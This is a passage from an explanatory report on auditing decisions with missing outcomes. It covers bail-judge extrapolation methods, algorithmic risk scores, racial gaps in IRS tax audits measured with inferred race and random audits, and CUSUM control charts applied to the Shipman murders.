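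The extrapolation also assumes that the line continues in the same way beyond the most lenient judges, where there are no data. It would miss a group of defendants whom every judge detains. The serious charges for which judges almost always deny bail make up about 0.8% of the sample, so they could change the overall average by less than one point. They might matter more in another court.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to the misconduct rate predicted from recorded features, which they could calculate for every defendant. The extrapolated averages were close to the true ones, although the confidence interval for white defendants narrowly missed the true average. This supports using lines to extrapolate, but the unrecorded risks could still follow a different pattern.

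Finally, the method works only if judges affect misconduct solely by deciding whom to release. If lenient judges also set conditions that made released people more likely to return to court, the line would mix the effect of release with the effect of those conditions. Arnold and colleagues consider this unlikely because bail judges handle only the bail decision, and cite earlier research that found no separate effect from the amount of bail.

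### From average risk to unequal treatment

Once the auditor knows a group's average risk, they can calculate how often judges detain people who would have committed no misconduct, without knowing who those people are. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants. Of all white defendants, 20.4% were released and committed misconduct, so 56.3% were released and did not. If the average risk is 34.6%, then 65.4% of all white defendants would have committed no misconduct if released. Judges therefore released 56.3/65.4, or 86%, of those defendants and detained the other 14%. The same calculation gives the other rates.

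| | White defendants | Black defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, among those who would commit no misconduct | 86.1% | 82.3% | 3.8 points |
| Released, among those who would commit misconduct | 59.0% | 53.0% | 6.0 points |

Weighting the two differences by how common each kind of defendant is gives a gap of about 4.7 points. Arnold and colleagues also adjusted for the court and the time of the hearing, which reduced the gap to 4.2 points. The overall difference in release rates was 6.8 points, so by this estimate 62% of it was unequal treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct, and the rest reflected different average risks. With the other two lines, the share was 79%.

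The conclusion that judges treated the groups unequally does not depend on the exact line. If white defendants' risk is 34.6%, the gap would vanish only if Black defendants' risk were 51.6%. That is nearly twice as far above the white figure as the largest estimate. The researchers also used lenient judges to bound the gap without drawing a line. The bounds were 2 and 9 points at a release rate of 80%, and 4 and 7 points at 90%.

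Like the COMPAS figures, this measure relies partly on arrests, so the 4.2 points leave out any bias in policing.

### Auditing an algorithm with the same judges

The same approach can test software that has never made a decision. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) trained a model on released defendants and set its cut-off so that it would release as many people as the judges did. For each race, they extrapolated the share of defendants whom the model would release and who would commit misconduct. The model recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This gap was nearly twice the judges' gap in the same cases, even though the model did not use race as an input.

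An auditor who used only released defendants would have found a gap 1.2 points smaller. Selective labels therefore made little difference to the result here, but the auditor could not have known that before making the correction.

*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) starts with a simple risk score based on 12 features, such as earlier convictions and the type of charge. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, Black defendants scored 2.5 points higher than white defendants. The paper then uses differences in judges' release rates to estimate how each feature relates to misconduct among all defendants, instead of only those released. Accounting for the missing outcomes in this way reduced the score's mean squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed the racial gap.

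The researchers removed the gap by adjusting the features before fitting the score. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, so the researchers subtracted that difference. They did the same for every other feature. The gap disappeared, and the error was still 12.1% lower than at the start. Almost all the gain in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes, and removing the racial gap reduced that gain very little. A court might still hesitate to use such a score, because the adjustment explicitly uses a defendant's race, which may be unlawful.

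The researchers also built adjusted scores using only released defendants, without correcting for the missing outcomes. The remaining racial gap was small and not statistically significant. A county with no variation between judges could therefore try the adjustment, but it would struggle to verify that it had worked.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently tried to draw firmer conclusions from fewer assumptions. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes new methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for judging an AI system with data collected while people were still making the decisions. The team clarified when the usual shortcuts are valid, improved on them, and demonstrated the new methods in a real criminal justice setting.

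Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether a different algorithm could be more accurate for both groups without being less fair. An auditor can sometimes answer this even when each algorithm's accuracy is very uncertain. Suppose two algorithms disagree about only 200 defendants, all of whom judges released. Because the algorithms agree about everyone in jail, those people's unknown outcomes affect both error rates equally, and the auditor can tell which algorithm makes fewer mistakes.

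Liu and colleagues extend this reasoning to all possible algorithms that use the same features. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in selection rates, which can be calculated without outcomes. Their test checks whether any pattern of missing outcomes could make the existing algorithm one of the best available. If none could, the method constructs a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. If outcomes are missing at random, the method can estimate the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness, for any measure of either. They have not yet applied the method to real decisions and are still developing the software.

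### If one system replaces the judges

Contraction and extrapolation both rely on differences between judges. Arnold and colleagues (2021) call the quasi-random assignment of decision-makers "one key requirement" of their approach. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the same kind of variation to train a model as well as evaluate one. A county that replaced its judges with one program and one cut-off would therefore probably make its future decisions harder to audit. This is an inference from how the methods work, which the studies above did not test.

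If a single program made all the decisions, there would be only one release rate and no lenient judge to start from. The auditor couldn't fit a line to a single point, and would have to use the worst-case bounds or estimate the missing outcomes from those of other defendants.

The program would decide only from recorded features, so an unrecorded tattoo could no longer influence who was jailed. That would make it safer to estimate jailed people's outcomes from those of released people with the same record. But the program would release no one above the cut-off, so there would be no released people with the same record as those it jailed. The auditor would have to assume that the pattern among lower-risk people continued above the cut-off.

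A mistake could then last indefinitely. Suppose 1,000 defendants a year share a feature that leads the program to estimate their risk of missing court at 60%, when it is really 20%. If judges released half of them at random, about 100 of the 500 would miss court instead of the predicted 300, and an auditor would quickly notice the error. If the program detains all 1,000, no outcome can contradict its estimate. Records from before the change would help for a while, but they become less reliable as policing and the courts change.

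The loss would be smaller if the program only advised judges, since they could still disagree with it. The more closely they followed its advice, the less variation would remain. Arnold and colleagues (2024) suggest that sudden policy changes could also provide the necessary variation. For instance, a county that raised its cut-off for a few months would learn about people between the old and new cut-offs, but not about those above both.

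The county could also deliberately release some people to learn about them. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, studies how to balance the harm such decisions may cause against the value of what they reveal. In the simplest case, which ignores differences between individuals, the best policy starts out lenient and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. In the example above, releasing a random 50 of the 1,000 defendants would be enough to test the program's prediction. If it were right, about 30 of them would miss court, give or take three or four, but at the true risk only about ten would.

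## American tax audits: random checks and unrecorded race

Courts rarely release defendants at random to find out what they would do, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, can run that kind of experiment at much less risk. It examines hundreds of thousands of tax returns a year because something about them suggests an error. Between 2010 and 2014 it also examined about 14,000 randomly chosen returns a year. The IRS calls both kinds of examination audits, although each examination covers only one taxpayer.

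In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of audit to study how the agency chooses which returns to examine. Their data covered 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 ordinary audits. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the software that selects most low-income returns does not use race. The agency does not ask for taxpayers' race, so the researchers had to measure the gap without knowing the race of anyone in their main dataset.

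### A gap larger than the overall audit rate

The IRS audited 0.54% of all returns for 2014. The audit rate for Black taxpayers was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points higher than for everyone else. The gap can exceed the overall rate because Black taxpayers filed only about an eighth of the returns.

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 for a family with three or more children. It is refundable, so if the credit exceeds the tax a person owes, the government pays them the difference. To count a child, a claimant must be related to the child and live with them for more than half the year. EITC claimants made up about 19% of taxpayers but received 52% of the ordinary audits, nearly all of them by post.

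A taxpayer who received an audit letter could not have seen the racial gap. In a typical letter, the IRS asks for proof, for example that a child lived with the claimant, and some recipients have made a mistake. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 124 of every 10,000 Black taxpayers and 43 of every 10,000 others, but recipients cannot tell from their letters whether they are among the extra 81. Asking friends whether they had been audited would not help much either. Even if everyone's race were known, a study would need about 2,000 taxpayers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

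### Inferring race from names and neighbourhoods

Elzayn and colleagues estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood, an area typically with 600 to 3,000 residents. They used mortgage applications for the racial make-up of first names, and census data for the racial make-up of surnames and neighbourhoods. For a joint return, they made the estimate for the person listed first.

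The method starts with the odds for a surname and multiplies them by two ratios:

odds of being Black = surname odds × [P(first name | Black)/P(first name | not Black)] × [P(neighbourhood | Black)/P(neighbourhood | not Black)]

Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black, a certain first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, and a Black person is three times as likely as someone else to live in a certain neighbourhood. The odds that a person with that full name in that neighbourhood is Black are 0.3/0.7 × 2 × 3, or about 2.6 to 1, which is a probability of 72%. The calculation assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably not quite true, but the method has performed well in earlier research.

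The estimate was fairly clear for most taxpayers. It was 10% or lower for 77% of all taxpayers and 90% or higher for 4.4%. For nearly a fifth, it fell in between.

A simple way to use these probabilities would be to label everyone above 50% as Black. When the researchers tried this on people whose race they knew, 35% of those labelled Black were not Black, and the label missed 32% of Black people. If such errors are unrelated to who gets audited, they make the gap between the groups look smaller. With true audit rates of 1.5% and 0.4%, the measured gap would be about 0.6 percentage points instead of 1.1.

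With a stricter cut-off of 90%, only 14% of the people labelled Black were not Black, but 71% of Black taxpayers went unlabelled. The Black taxpayers who were labelled had distinctive names and lived in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If they were also poorer and more likely to be audited than other Black taxpayers, the measured gap would be too large.

### Two estimates on either side of the truth

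Elzayn and colleagues kept the probabilities and used them in two ways. Write bᵢ for taxpayer i's probability of being Black, and set Yᵢ to 1 if the IRS audited that taxpayer and 0 if it did not. The first estimate compares two weighted averages:

Black audit rate = ΣbᵢYᵢ/Σbᵢ

other audit rate = Σ(1 − bᵢ)Yᵢ/Σ(1 − bᵢ)

A taxpayer with a 72% probability of being Black counts as 0.72 of a Black taxpayer and 0.28 of a non-Black taxpayer. The second estimate is the slope of a straight line fitted to the audit rate against b, the probability that a taxpayer is Black.

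The example below shows how they can differ. It has 2,000 taxpayers, and the last four columns contain facts that the researcher cannot see.

| Probability of being Black | Black taxpayers | Black taxpayers audited | Other taxpayers | Other taxpayers audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 3 | 900 | 9 |
| 90% | 900 | 36 | 100 | 2 |

The true audit rates are 39 in 1,000 and 11 in 1,000, a gap of 2.8 points. The researcher sees only 12 audits in the first row and 38 in the second. The weighted averages are (0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 38)/1,000, or 3.54%, and (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 38)/1,000, or 1.46%. They differ by 2.08 points, which is too small. The line rises from 1.2% to 3.8% as b increases by 0.8, so its slope is 2.6/0.8, or 3.25 points, which is too large.

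The weighted averages underestimate the gap because they apply the same audit rate to everyone in a row, although the rate for Black taxpayers in each row is two points higher than for the others. The slope overestimates it because, within each race, the audit rate is one point higher in the second row than in the first, and the slope includes that difference as if it were due to race.

Elzayn and colleagues proved that this holds in general, provided the probabilities are calibrated. If B is 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 for anyone else, and D is the true gap, then with enough data the two estimates approach

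weighted averages: D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)]/Var(B)

slope: D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)]/Var(b)

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The true gap lies between the estimates if both covariances are positive. The first is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, it audits those with higher estimated probabilities more often. If one covariance is positive and the other negative, the estimates are either both too high or both too low, and the range between them excludes the true gap.

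There are reasons to expect both to be positive. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and unmarried parents may have more trouble meeting the rules on children. Names and addresses therefore probably do not capture everything that links race to audits. Some research also finds that Black people with more distinctive names have lower incomes. An earlier method avoids these conditions by allowing every pattern consistent with the data, like the worst-case bounds for bail. In the tax data, it could not establish which group was audited more often.

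The gap between the two estimates depends on how well names and addresses predict race. The smaller estimate equals the larger one multiplied by Var(b)/[E(b)(1 − E(b))], which is 0.64 in the example and about 0.60 in the real data. If every probability b were 0 or 1, this ratio would be 1 and the estimates would agree. Adding more tax returns would not narrow the gap. When the researchers predicted race from neighbourhoods alone, the range widened from 0.81–1.34 points to 0.70–1.74.

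### Checking the conditions against voter records

To test whether the covariances were positive, the researchers needed some taxpayers whose race they knew. North Carolina's voter register records race, which voters had to state until 1993 and could omit afterwards. Treasury staff matched the register to tax returns by name and address, and linked about 2.5 million people, or 47% of the state's taxpayers. The tests used the 1.6 million with the necessary information.

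Both covariances were positive, and chance was very unlikely to explain either. The racial gap in this group, which the researchers could calculate directly, was 0.84 points, or 1.28 after they reweighted the group to resemble taxpayers nationally. Both figures lie within the range they had estimated without knowing anyone's race. Voter records from six other states gave similar results, although fewer taxpayers matched. People who register to vote and have a stable address may still differ from those who don't.

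The conditions also held among people who claimed the EITC, where the gap was between 1.95 and 2.89 points. Among everyone else, the estimated gap was 0.10 to 0.18 points, but the researchers could not confirm that the second covariance was positive, so the true gap may be larger. By their preferred calculation, the gap among EITC claimants accounted for 70% to 73% of the overall gap. Another fifth arose because Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit, and claimants are audited more often. Other reasonable ways of dividing the overall gap put the first share between 32% and 83%.

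### What random audits reveal

A higher audit rate for Black claimants might be justified if they underreported more tax than other claimants. Ordinary audits cannot show whether they did, because the IRS learns how much tax a person underreported only if it audits them, a problem known as selective labels.

The missing outcomes come from random audits under the IRS's National Research Program, which picks returns at random within categories of taxpayer and has examiners check nearly every line. Since the chance of selection in each category is known, researchers can weight the results to represent all taxpayers. Elzayn and colleagues pooled 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 and focused on those of EITC claimants.

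They first compared people who had underreported similar amounts, using Bayes' rule:

P(audited | race, amount) = P(amount | audited, race) × P(audited | race)/P(amount | race)

Suppose the IRS audits 3% of a group, and 20% of the people it audits underreported by about $5,000, compared with 10% of the whole group. The audit rate among people who underreported by that amount is then 0.20 × 3%/0.10, or 6%. The 20% can be calculated from ordinary audits, but estimating the 10% requires random audits.

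At every level of underreporting, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others, so the size of their errors did not explain the gap. Even a random audit can miss unreported income, but the researchers expect this to matter mainly for the very rich. This would distort the comparison only if examiners missed different amounts for Black and other claimants.

### Credits or total tax

Random audits also let researchers test selection rules that the agency has never used. Elzayn and colleagues treated the randomly audited EITC claimants as the whole population and ranked them by different rules. For each rule, they simulated auditing the top 1.45%, the share of claimants the IRS actually audited. Because examiners had already checked all these returns, the researchers knew what audits under each rule would have found.

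Two rules ranked people by how much they had overclaimed in refundable credits, and two by their total underreported tax, including tax on undeclared income. In each pair, one rule used the true amounts, which no agency could know in advance, and the other used a model's predictions from information available before an audit. The researchers always trained the model on four-fifths of the returns and tested it on the rest.

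| Ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Underreported tax found per year | Examiners' time per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $13 million |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion | $23 million |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $134 million |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion | $99 million |

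The actual audit rates were 2.99% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others, close to the first row. Changing the prediction target from credits to total tax reversed the gap and found more money. As with the hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness, the choice of what to predict largely determined which group the software favoured.

Because credits have a maximum value and undeclared income does not, the largest errors came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough to claim the EITC. These people were disproportionately not Black. By the weighted averages, 0.21% of non-Black claimants were in the top 1% for undeclared business income, compared with 0.05% of Black claimants. Black claimants were more likely to have wrongly claimed a child (26.6%, compared with 16.3% of others), partly because the law usually doesn't let an unmarried person claim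 a partner's child, even if they help support that child.

The IRS keeps the details of its selection system secret. It showed them to some of the researchers but limited what they could publish. The researchers concluded that the focus on credits contributed to the gap because official documents describe that aim, and because the audits closely followed the researchers' own predictions of credit overclaims. This is good evidence, but outsiders can't check it against the software.

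Targeting credit overclaims explains only part of the gap. Ranking people by their true overclaims produced a gap of about 1.1 points, while the actual gap was at least 1.95. Prediction errors probably account for some of the rest. The IRS uses birth records to check whether claimants are related to the children they list, and the father was missing from these records for 53.6% of children claimed by Black taxpayers, compared with 36.9% for others. When the researchers removed six unevenly distributed inputs from their own model of credit overclaims, the gap fell substantially and the model performed about as well.

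Ordinary audits can also produce misleading labels, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Tax Enforcement* (2024). If a claimant did not answer the letter, the IRS withheld the refund and recorded that it had corrected an error. In fiscal years 2017 to 2022, between 25% and 36% of audits from its main selection system ended without an answer. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Software that learns from these records may therefore select people who won't answer instead of people who have made a mistake. IRS officials replied that few of the people who did not answer would have qualified for what they had claimed, and that the records overstated errors by similar amounts for Black and other taxpayers.

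### What random checks cost

Random audits take examiners longer than ordinary audits because they cover almost the whole return. According to Elzayn and colleagues, the examiner's time for an EITC claimant without substantial business income costs about $264 in a random audit and $23 in an ordinary one. For the 7% or so of claimants with substantial business income, the figures are $1,111 and $370. At those rates, 10,000 random audits of EITC claimants would cost about $3.2 million, not counting overheads or appeals.

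The agency also gives up the money those examiners could have brought in through other audits. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, estimate that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes. At the higher rate, spending $3.2 million on audits would bring in more than $38 million. The net loss would be smaller because random audits also recover some tax.

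Audits also burden taxpayers. An ordinary postal audit takes them about 30 hours, and Elzayn and colleagues estimate the total cost of responding at $643. For 10,000 people, that comes to 300,000 hours and $6.4 million, which is twice what the agency spends on examiners. A full random audit probably takes longer. Some of this burden falls on people who filed correctly and would not have been audited under a better selection system.

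Fewer random audits would reduce these costs but make rare errors hard to study. If race were known, about 245 claimants from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in wrongly claimed children. Detecting the difference in the largest amounts of hidden business income would take about 7,950 from each group. Because the IRS has to infer race, estimating these differences with a fitted line would take roughly 50% more claimants for the same precision. The rare business income errors reversed the racial gap in the simulations, so a small sample could have missed the study's most useful finding.

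The alternative selection rule, which focuses on total tax, would raise the share of audits involving substantial business income from 3% to 93%. Examiners' time would cost an extra $121 million a year, and the audits would uncover an extra $1.8 billion, though the IRS would not collect all of it. An agency that couldn't quickly hire experienced examiners would have to audit fewer claimants.

### The official response

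The IRS had been auditing Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers for years before anyone measured it. Elzayn and colleagues concentrated on returns for 2014, the latest year with nearly complete results, because some audits take up to six years to finish. They found similar gaps for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018. They released the first version of their paper in January 2023, about eight years after people filed their 2014 returns, and published the final version in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

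The IRS commissioner acknowledged the disparity in May 2023. The agency's own researchers had also found it, and pointed to outdated models and incomplete family records. The IRS then worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in parents missing from the records, introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned trials of two others. One trial began in August 2024 and targets overstated business expenses, partly to test whether auditing more complex returns would find more tax and reduce the disparity.

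GAO's April 2024 review found basic weaknesses in the older system. Some of its risk scores differed by sex, and the IRS had not updated them since 2001. The scoring model that the agency had just replaced could rate a return as less risky than one that broke only some of the same rules. The IRS accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, which included reporting its results without the unanswered audits and checking the reliability of its family records.

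The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity could not yet tell whether the changes would work. Its *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) recommended collecting data on taxpayers' race. This would remove the need to infer race, but taxpayers would have to trust the agency with the information, and those who declined to answer would leave the same kind of gap in the data as New York's job applicants did.

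The IRS also cut the number of EITC audits. The division responsible for most of them started 86,521 in fiscal year 2024, down 53% from 183,607, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). This spares many people an audit but does not by itself make the selection fairer. If the IRS had cut all EITC audits for 2014 by 53%, the rates of 2.99% and 1.04% would have fallen to about 1.41% and 0.49%. The gap would have shrunk from 1.95 percentage points to 0.92, but Black claimants would still have been 2.9 times as likely to be audited.

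The IRS therefore needs to decide which measure to improve. In May 2025, TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity. The IRS planned to wait until most of the audits under the new model had closed, then estimate the race of the people audited. It agreed to monitor the results every year, but had not decided how to use them.

IRS officials told TIGTA that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, whatever their race. To test the new model against that standard, the agency would have to combine ordinary audits with random ones, as Elzayn and colleagues did.

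In July 2026, GAO still listed all six of its recommendations as open, and the latest progress it reported was from January 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS had 126 uses of AI in operation or development by June 2025, up from ten on its first list in 2022. During 2025, the IRS research division, which also estimates taxpayers' race, lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, leaving the agency with fewer staff who could work on the recommendations. There appears to be no public estimate yet of the racial gap under the scoring model introduced in 2024.

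## Deaths under one family doctor: control charts and repeated testing

Researchers measured the racial gap in American tax audits years after the audits took place. To catch a systematic error while it is happening, an organisation has to check its figures as they arrive, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Factories faced this problem first and used control charts to manage it. Medical statisticians later adapted the charts to monitor patient deaths, and applied them to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, a British family doctor who murdered more than 200 people before police arrested him in 1998.

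These deaths involved no software, but they were hard to detect for the same reason a model's errors are, because each one had an innocent explanation. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes an 81-year-old woman with a bad chest whom the family doctor Harold Shipman was due to visit in January 1986. Relatives found her dead on the sofa, and nobody concluded that Shipman had killed her until 16 years later. In 2001, Richard Baker compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed for people who died at home or in his practice with the number expected from other local doctors. Among people over 64, Shipman had signed about 224 more than expected. A year later, a public inquiry confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in the same age group.

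Another British inquiry had already faced a similar question about heart surgery on babies at Bristol Royal Infirmary. These operations are dangerous in any hospital, so a single death proved little about the surgeons. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a running test to the hospital's operations on children under one between 1984 and 1995. The test could have raised an alarm once the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published. The hospital could already count its own deaths, but a test also needs an expected death rate, which has to come from outside the hospital.

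### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose a health authority tests every doctor's death rate once a year and investigates any result that chance would produce 5% of the time. Over 20 years, a doctor whose patients die at the normal rate has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, the same chance as in an audit that makes 20 independent comparisons of a fair hiring system. England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors, so the authority would investigate about 1,350 innocent ones in the first year.

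Testing the running total instead of each year separately makes false alarms accumulate more slowly, but they still accumulate. If someone applies an ordinary 5% test to the total after each equal batch of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% by the second test, 14% by the fifth and 25% by the twentieth. If the testing never stops, a false alarm is certain, because a total that moves only by chance will eventually pass the test's limit of 1.96 standard deviations, or any other fixed number of standard deviations.

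### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test, which allows for this. After each new case, the tester calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be if there were a fault than if there were none. The test continues until this ratio is high enough to raise the alarm or low enough to rule out the fault.

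Suppose the tester raises the alarm only when the results are at least A times as likely with the fault. Every sequence of results that ends in an alarm is then at most 1/A times as likely without the fault. Adding up all those sequences gives

P(alarm, no fault) ≤ P(alarm, fault)/A

The sum includes alarms after any number of cases, so it makes no difference how often the tester looks. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fault, A is 0.80/0.05, or 16. By the same reasoning, the tester rules out the fault when the ratio falls to 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. Testers usually work with natural logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so the two limits become 2.77 and −1.56.

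Wald's test suits a batch of shells, which needs no more testing once it is accepted. A hospital has to keep monitoring its surgeons, because one who passes today may get worse next year. If the hospital ignored the lower limit and let the sum keep falling, later deaths would have to offset years of good results before the sum could reach the upper limit.

### The risk-adjusted CUSUM

The CUSUM chart solves this by never letting the sum fall below zero. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, set out the version that also adjusts for each patient's risk. If p is the patient's expected probability of death and R is the increase in the odds that the chart should detect, the score for each patient is

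death: log[R/(1 − p + Rp)]

survival: log[1/(1 − p + Rp)]

The hospital adds each score to the running sum and replaces any negative result with zero.

For a patient with a 10% risk of death, doubling the odds from 1:9 to 2:9 raises the probability of death to 18.2%. A death is therefore 1.82 times as likely if the odds have doubled, so it adds log(2/1.1), or about 0.60, to a chart tuned to detect that doubling. A survival is slightly less likely if the odds have doubled, so it subtracts about 0.10.

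| Patient | Outcome | Score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Survives | −0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | Dies | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Survives | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Survives | −0.10 | 0.41 |
| 5 | Dies | +0.60 | 1.01 |
| 6 to 15 | All survive | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| 16 | Survives | −0.10 | 0 |

One death in every seven patients or so keeps the sum roughly level, and a higher rate pushes it up.

The scores change with the patient's risk. A death raises the sum by 0.68 if the patient's risk was 1%, but by only 0.29 if it was 50%. A surgeon also gets more credit when very sick patients survive, because a survival at 50% risk subtracts 0.41. The scores therefore depend on the model that supplies the risks. An auditor can also use the chart on an AI model, with the model's own predictions as the expected risks.

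Steiner and Woodall compared the CUSUM with a popular chart that adds up expected deaths minus actual ones. In one set of simulations, a surgeon with a normal 10% death rate lost six patients in a row shortly before the hundredth operation. Six deaths add 3.59 to the CUSUM, and its limit was 3.4, so it signalled every time. The other chart was past its limit in only 32% of the simulations, partly because earlier good results offset some of the deaths.

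### Choosing the limit

Statisticians judge a chart by its average run length, the average number of cases before it signals. The run length should be long when nothing is wrong and short when there is a problem. With a limit of 3.4, the chart for patients at 10% risk gives a false alarm about once every 1,300 patients. The other figures below come from a standard approximation.

| Limit | Patients between false alarms | Patients needed to detect doubled odds |
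|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | About 250 | About 45 |
| 3.4 | About 1,300 | About 90 |
| 5.0 | About 7,000 | About 140 |

Raising the limit by 0.69, which is log 2, roughly doubles the time between false alarms but delays detection by only about 23 patients. A high limit therefore makes sense if a false alarm does serious damage. But those 23 patients include about four deaths, nearly two more than normal, and someone has to decide whether fewer false alarms justify the extra deaths.

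Even with an average of 1,300 patients between false alarms, a large hospital group with 100 competent surgeons, each operating on 200 such patients a year, would get about 15 false alarms annually.

### When a chart could have caught Shipman

Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that a running test could have raised an alarm about Shipman in 1985, 13 years before his arrest, or only in 1997, about a year before it. The date depended on the data source and the doctors used for comparison.

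Scottish figures suggest why it matters which deaths an auditor counts. In an average practice with 5,400 patients, about 59 die each year, but only about 16 die outside hospitals and other institutions. Chance typically moves the first number by about eight and the second by about four. If a doctor murders ten patients a year in their homes, the excess is 1.3 times the normal variation in all deaths but 2.5 times that in deaths outside institutions. An auditor who knew how Shipman killed his patients would choose the second count, but no auditor knew this in 1985.

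The 1985 alarm was also only theoretical, because nobody collected death rates for individual family doctors. Even with perfect records, it would have come late, since the woman who died on her sofa a few weeks afterwards was already the 65th of the victims the inquiry identified.

### The pilot on 1,009 doctors

The inquiry asked researchers at Imperial College London whether routine monitoring would work. They linked existing records for 1,009 family doctors and ran a CUSUM on each doctor's annual death rate from 1993 to 1999. The rates still varied more than 30-fold after adjusting for patients' age, so the team allowed for differences between doctors' patients that the records did not capture.

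In the early 1990s, about ten more of Shipman's patients died each year than expected. Plus Magazine's *Could maths have caught Shipman* puts this at 1.7 units above average on the pilot's scale. If a unit is one standard deviation, chance alone would put about 45 of the 1,009 doctors at least that high each year. After four such years, his total would be 3.4 standard deviations above average, and chance would be expected to put fewer than one doctor that high. By 1998 his excess was nearly 40 deaths, or 6.6 units, which stands out in a single year.

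Twelve doctors crossed the limit, including Shipman. His chart crossed it about 18 months before anyone raised concerns, according to *Witness statement of Edile Mohammed Nur Murdoch* (Murdoch, 2024). The other 11 probably crossed it innocently, because many of their patients lived in care homes. Adding up results over several years removes the effect of bad luck, which changes from year to year. It doesn't remove the effect of care homes, because their residents die at a high rate every year, so their doctors' charts climb as Shipman's did.

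*An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) checked the five West Sussex doctors among the 11. Their patients died at 1.45 to 2.39 times the county's rate for people of the same age and sex. More than a third of the deaths were in nursing homes, and the doctors with the highest share of such deaths also had the highest death rates. Two experienced doctors read the notes of 153 patients who had died and found no evidence of poor care.

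The care-home explanation is likely but not proven. The records did not include how many care-home residents each doctor looked after, so Billett and colleagues could not calculate a death rate for those residents. In 39 cases, the notes had too little detail for either reviewer to say whether they would have signed the certificate. Billett and colleagues point out that care in nursing homes can be poor, so a high death rate there may still deserve attention. The investigation was slow and expensive, although it covered only one year for each doctor.

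If the charts had signalled at the same rate for the other 26,000 or so doctors in England and Wales, a national system would have flagged nearly 300 innocent doctors over seven years. The pilot's areas may not have been typical, but even half that number would be a lot of innocent doctors to investigate for murder.

### Doubts about monitoring family doctors

Spiegelhalter and Best thought monitoring was feasible if the data were good and people treated a signal as a reason to look further. Scottish researchers were more sceptical after testing the idea in 2008. By then patients registered with a practice rather than an individual doctor, so a murderer's victims would be mixed in with the patients of several colleagues. Shipman killed more than 100 people while working in a practice with seven doctors.

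The researchers simulated 75 practices over three years and added deaths to one of them. They stopped at three years because doctors move, and a murderer who knew about the monitoring could move on purpose. When it counted all deaths, the most sensitive CUSUM detected ten murders a year in 53% of simulations if the practice's normal death rate was fairly low, and in 95% if it was fairly high. For five murders a year, the figures were 27% and 86%. Counting only deaths outside institutions raised the detection rate for ten murders a year to at least 95%.

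The researchers then ran the charts on real deaths outside institutions at 998 Scottish practices. The most sensitive setting flagged 28% of the practices, and the strictest CUSUM still flagged 15%. Nobody investigated these practices, but it is hard to believe that more than a tiny fraction employed a murderer. The researchers concluded that a system that needs 30 or more murders before it signals is not meaningfully effective, and that closer checks on each death would do more good. They were probably right for this kind of crime, because a second doctor who examines the body might notice something after one death, while no chart can detect a murderer that early.

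### Thousands of charts at once

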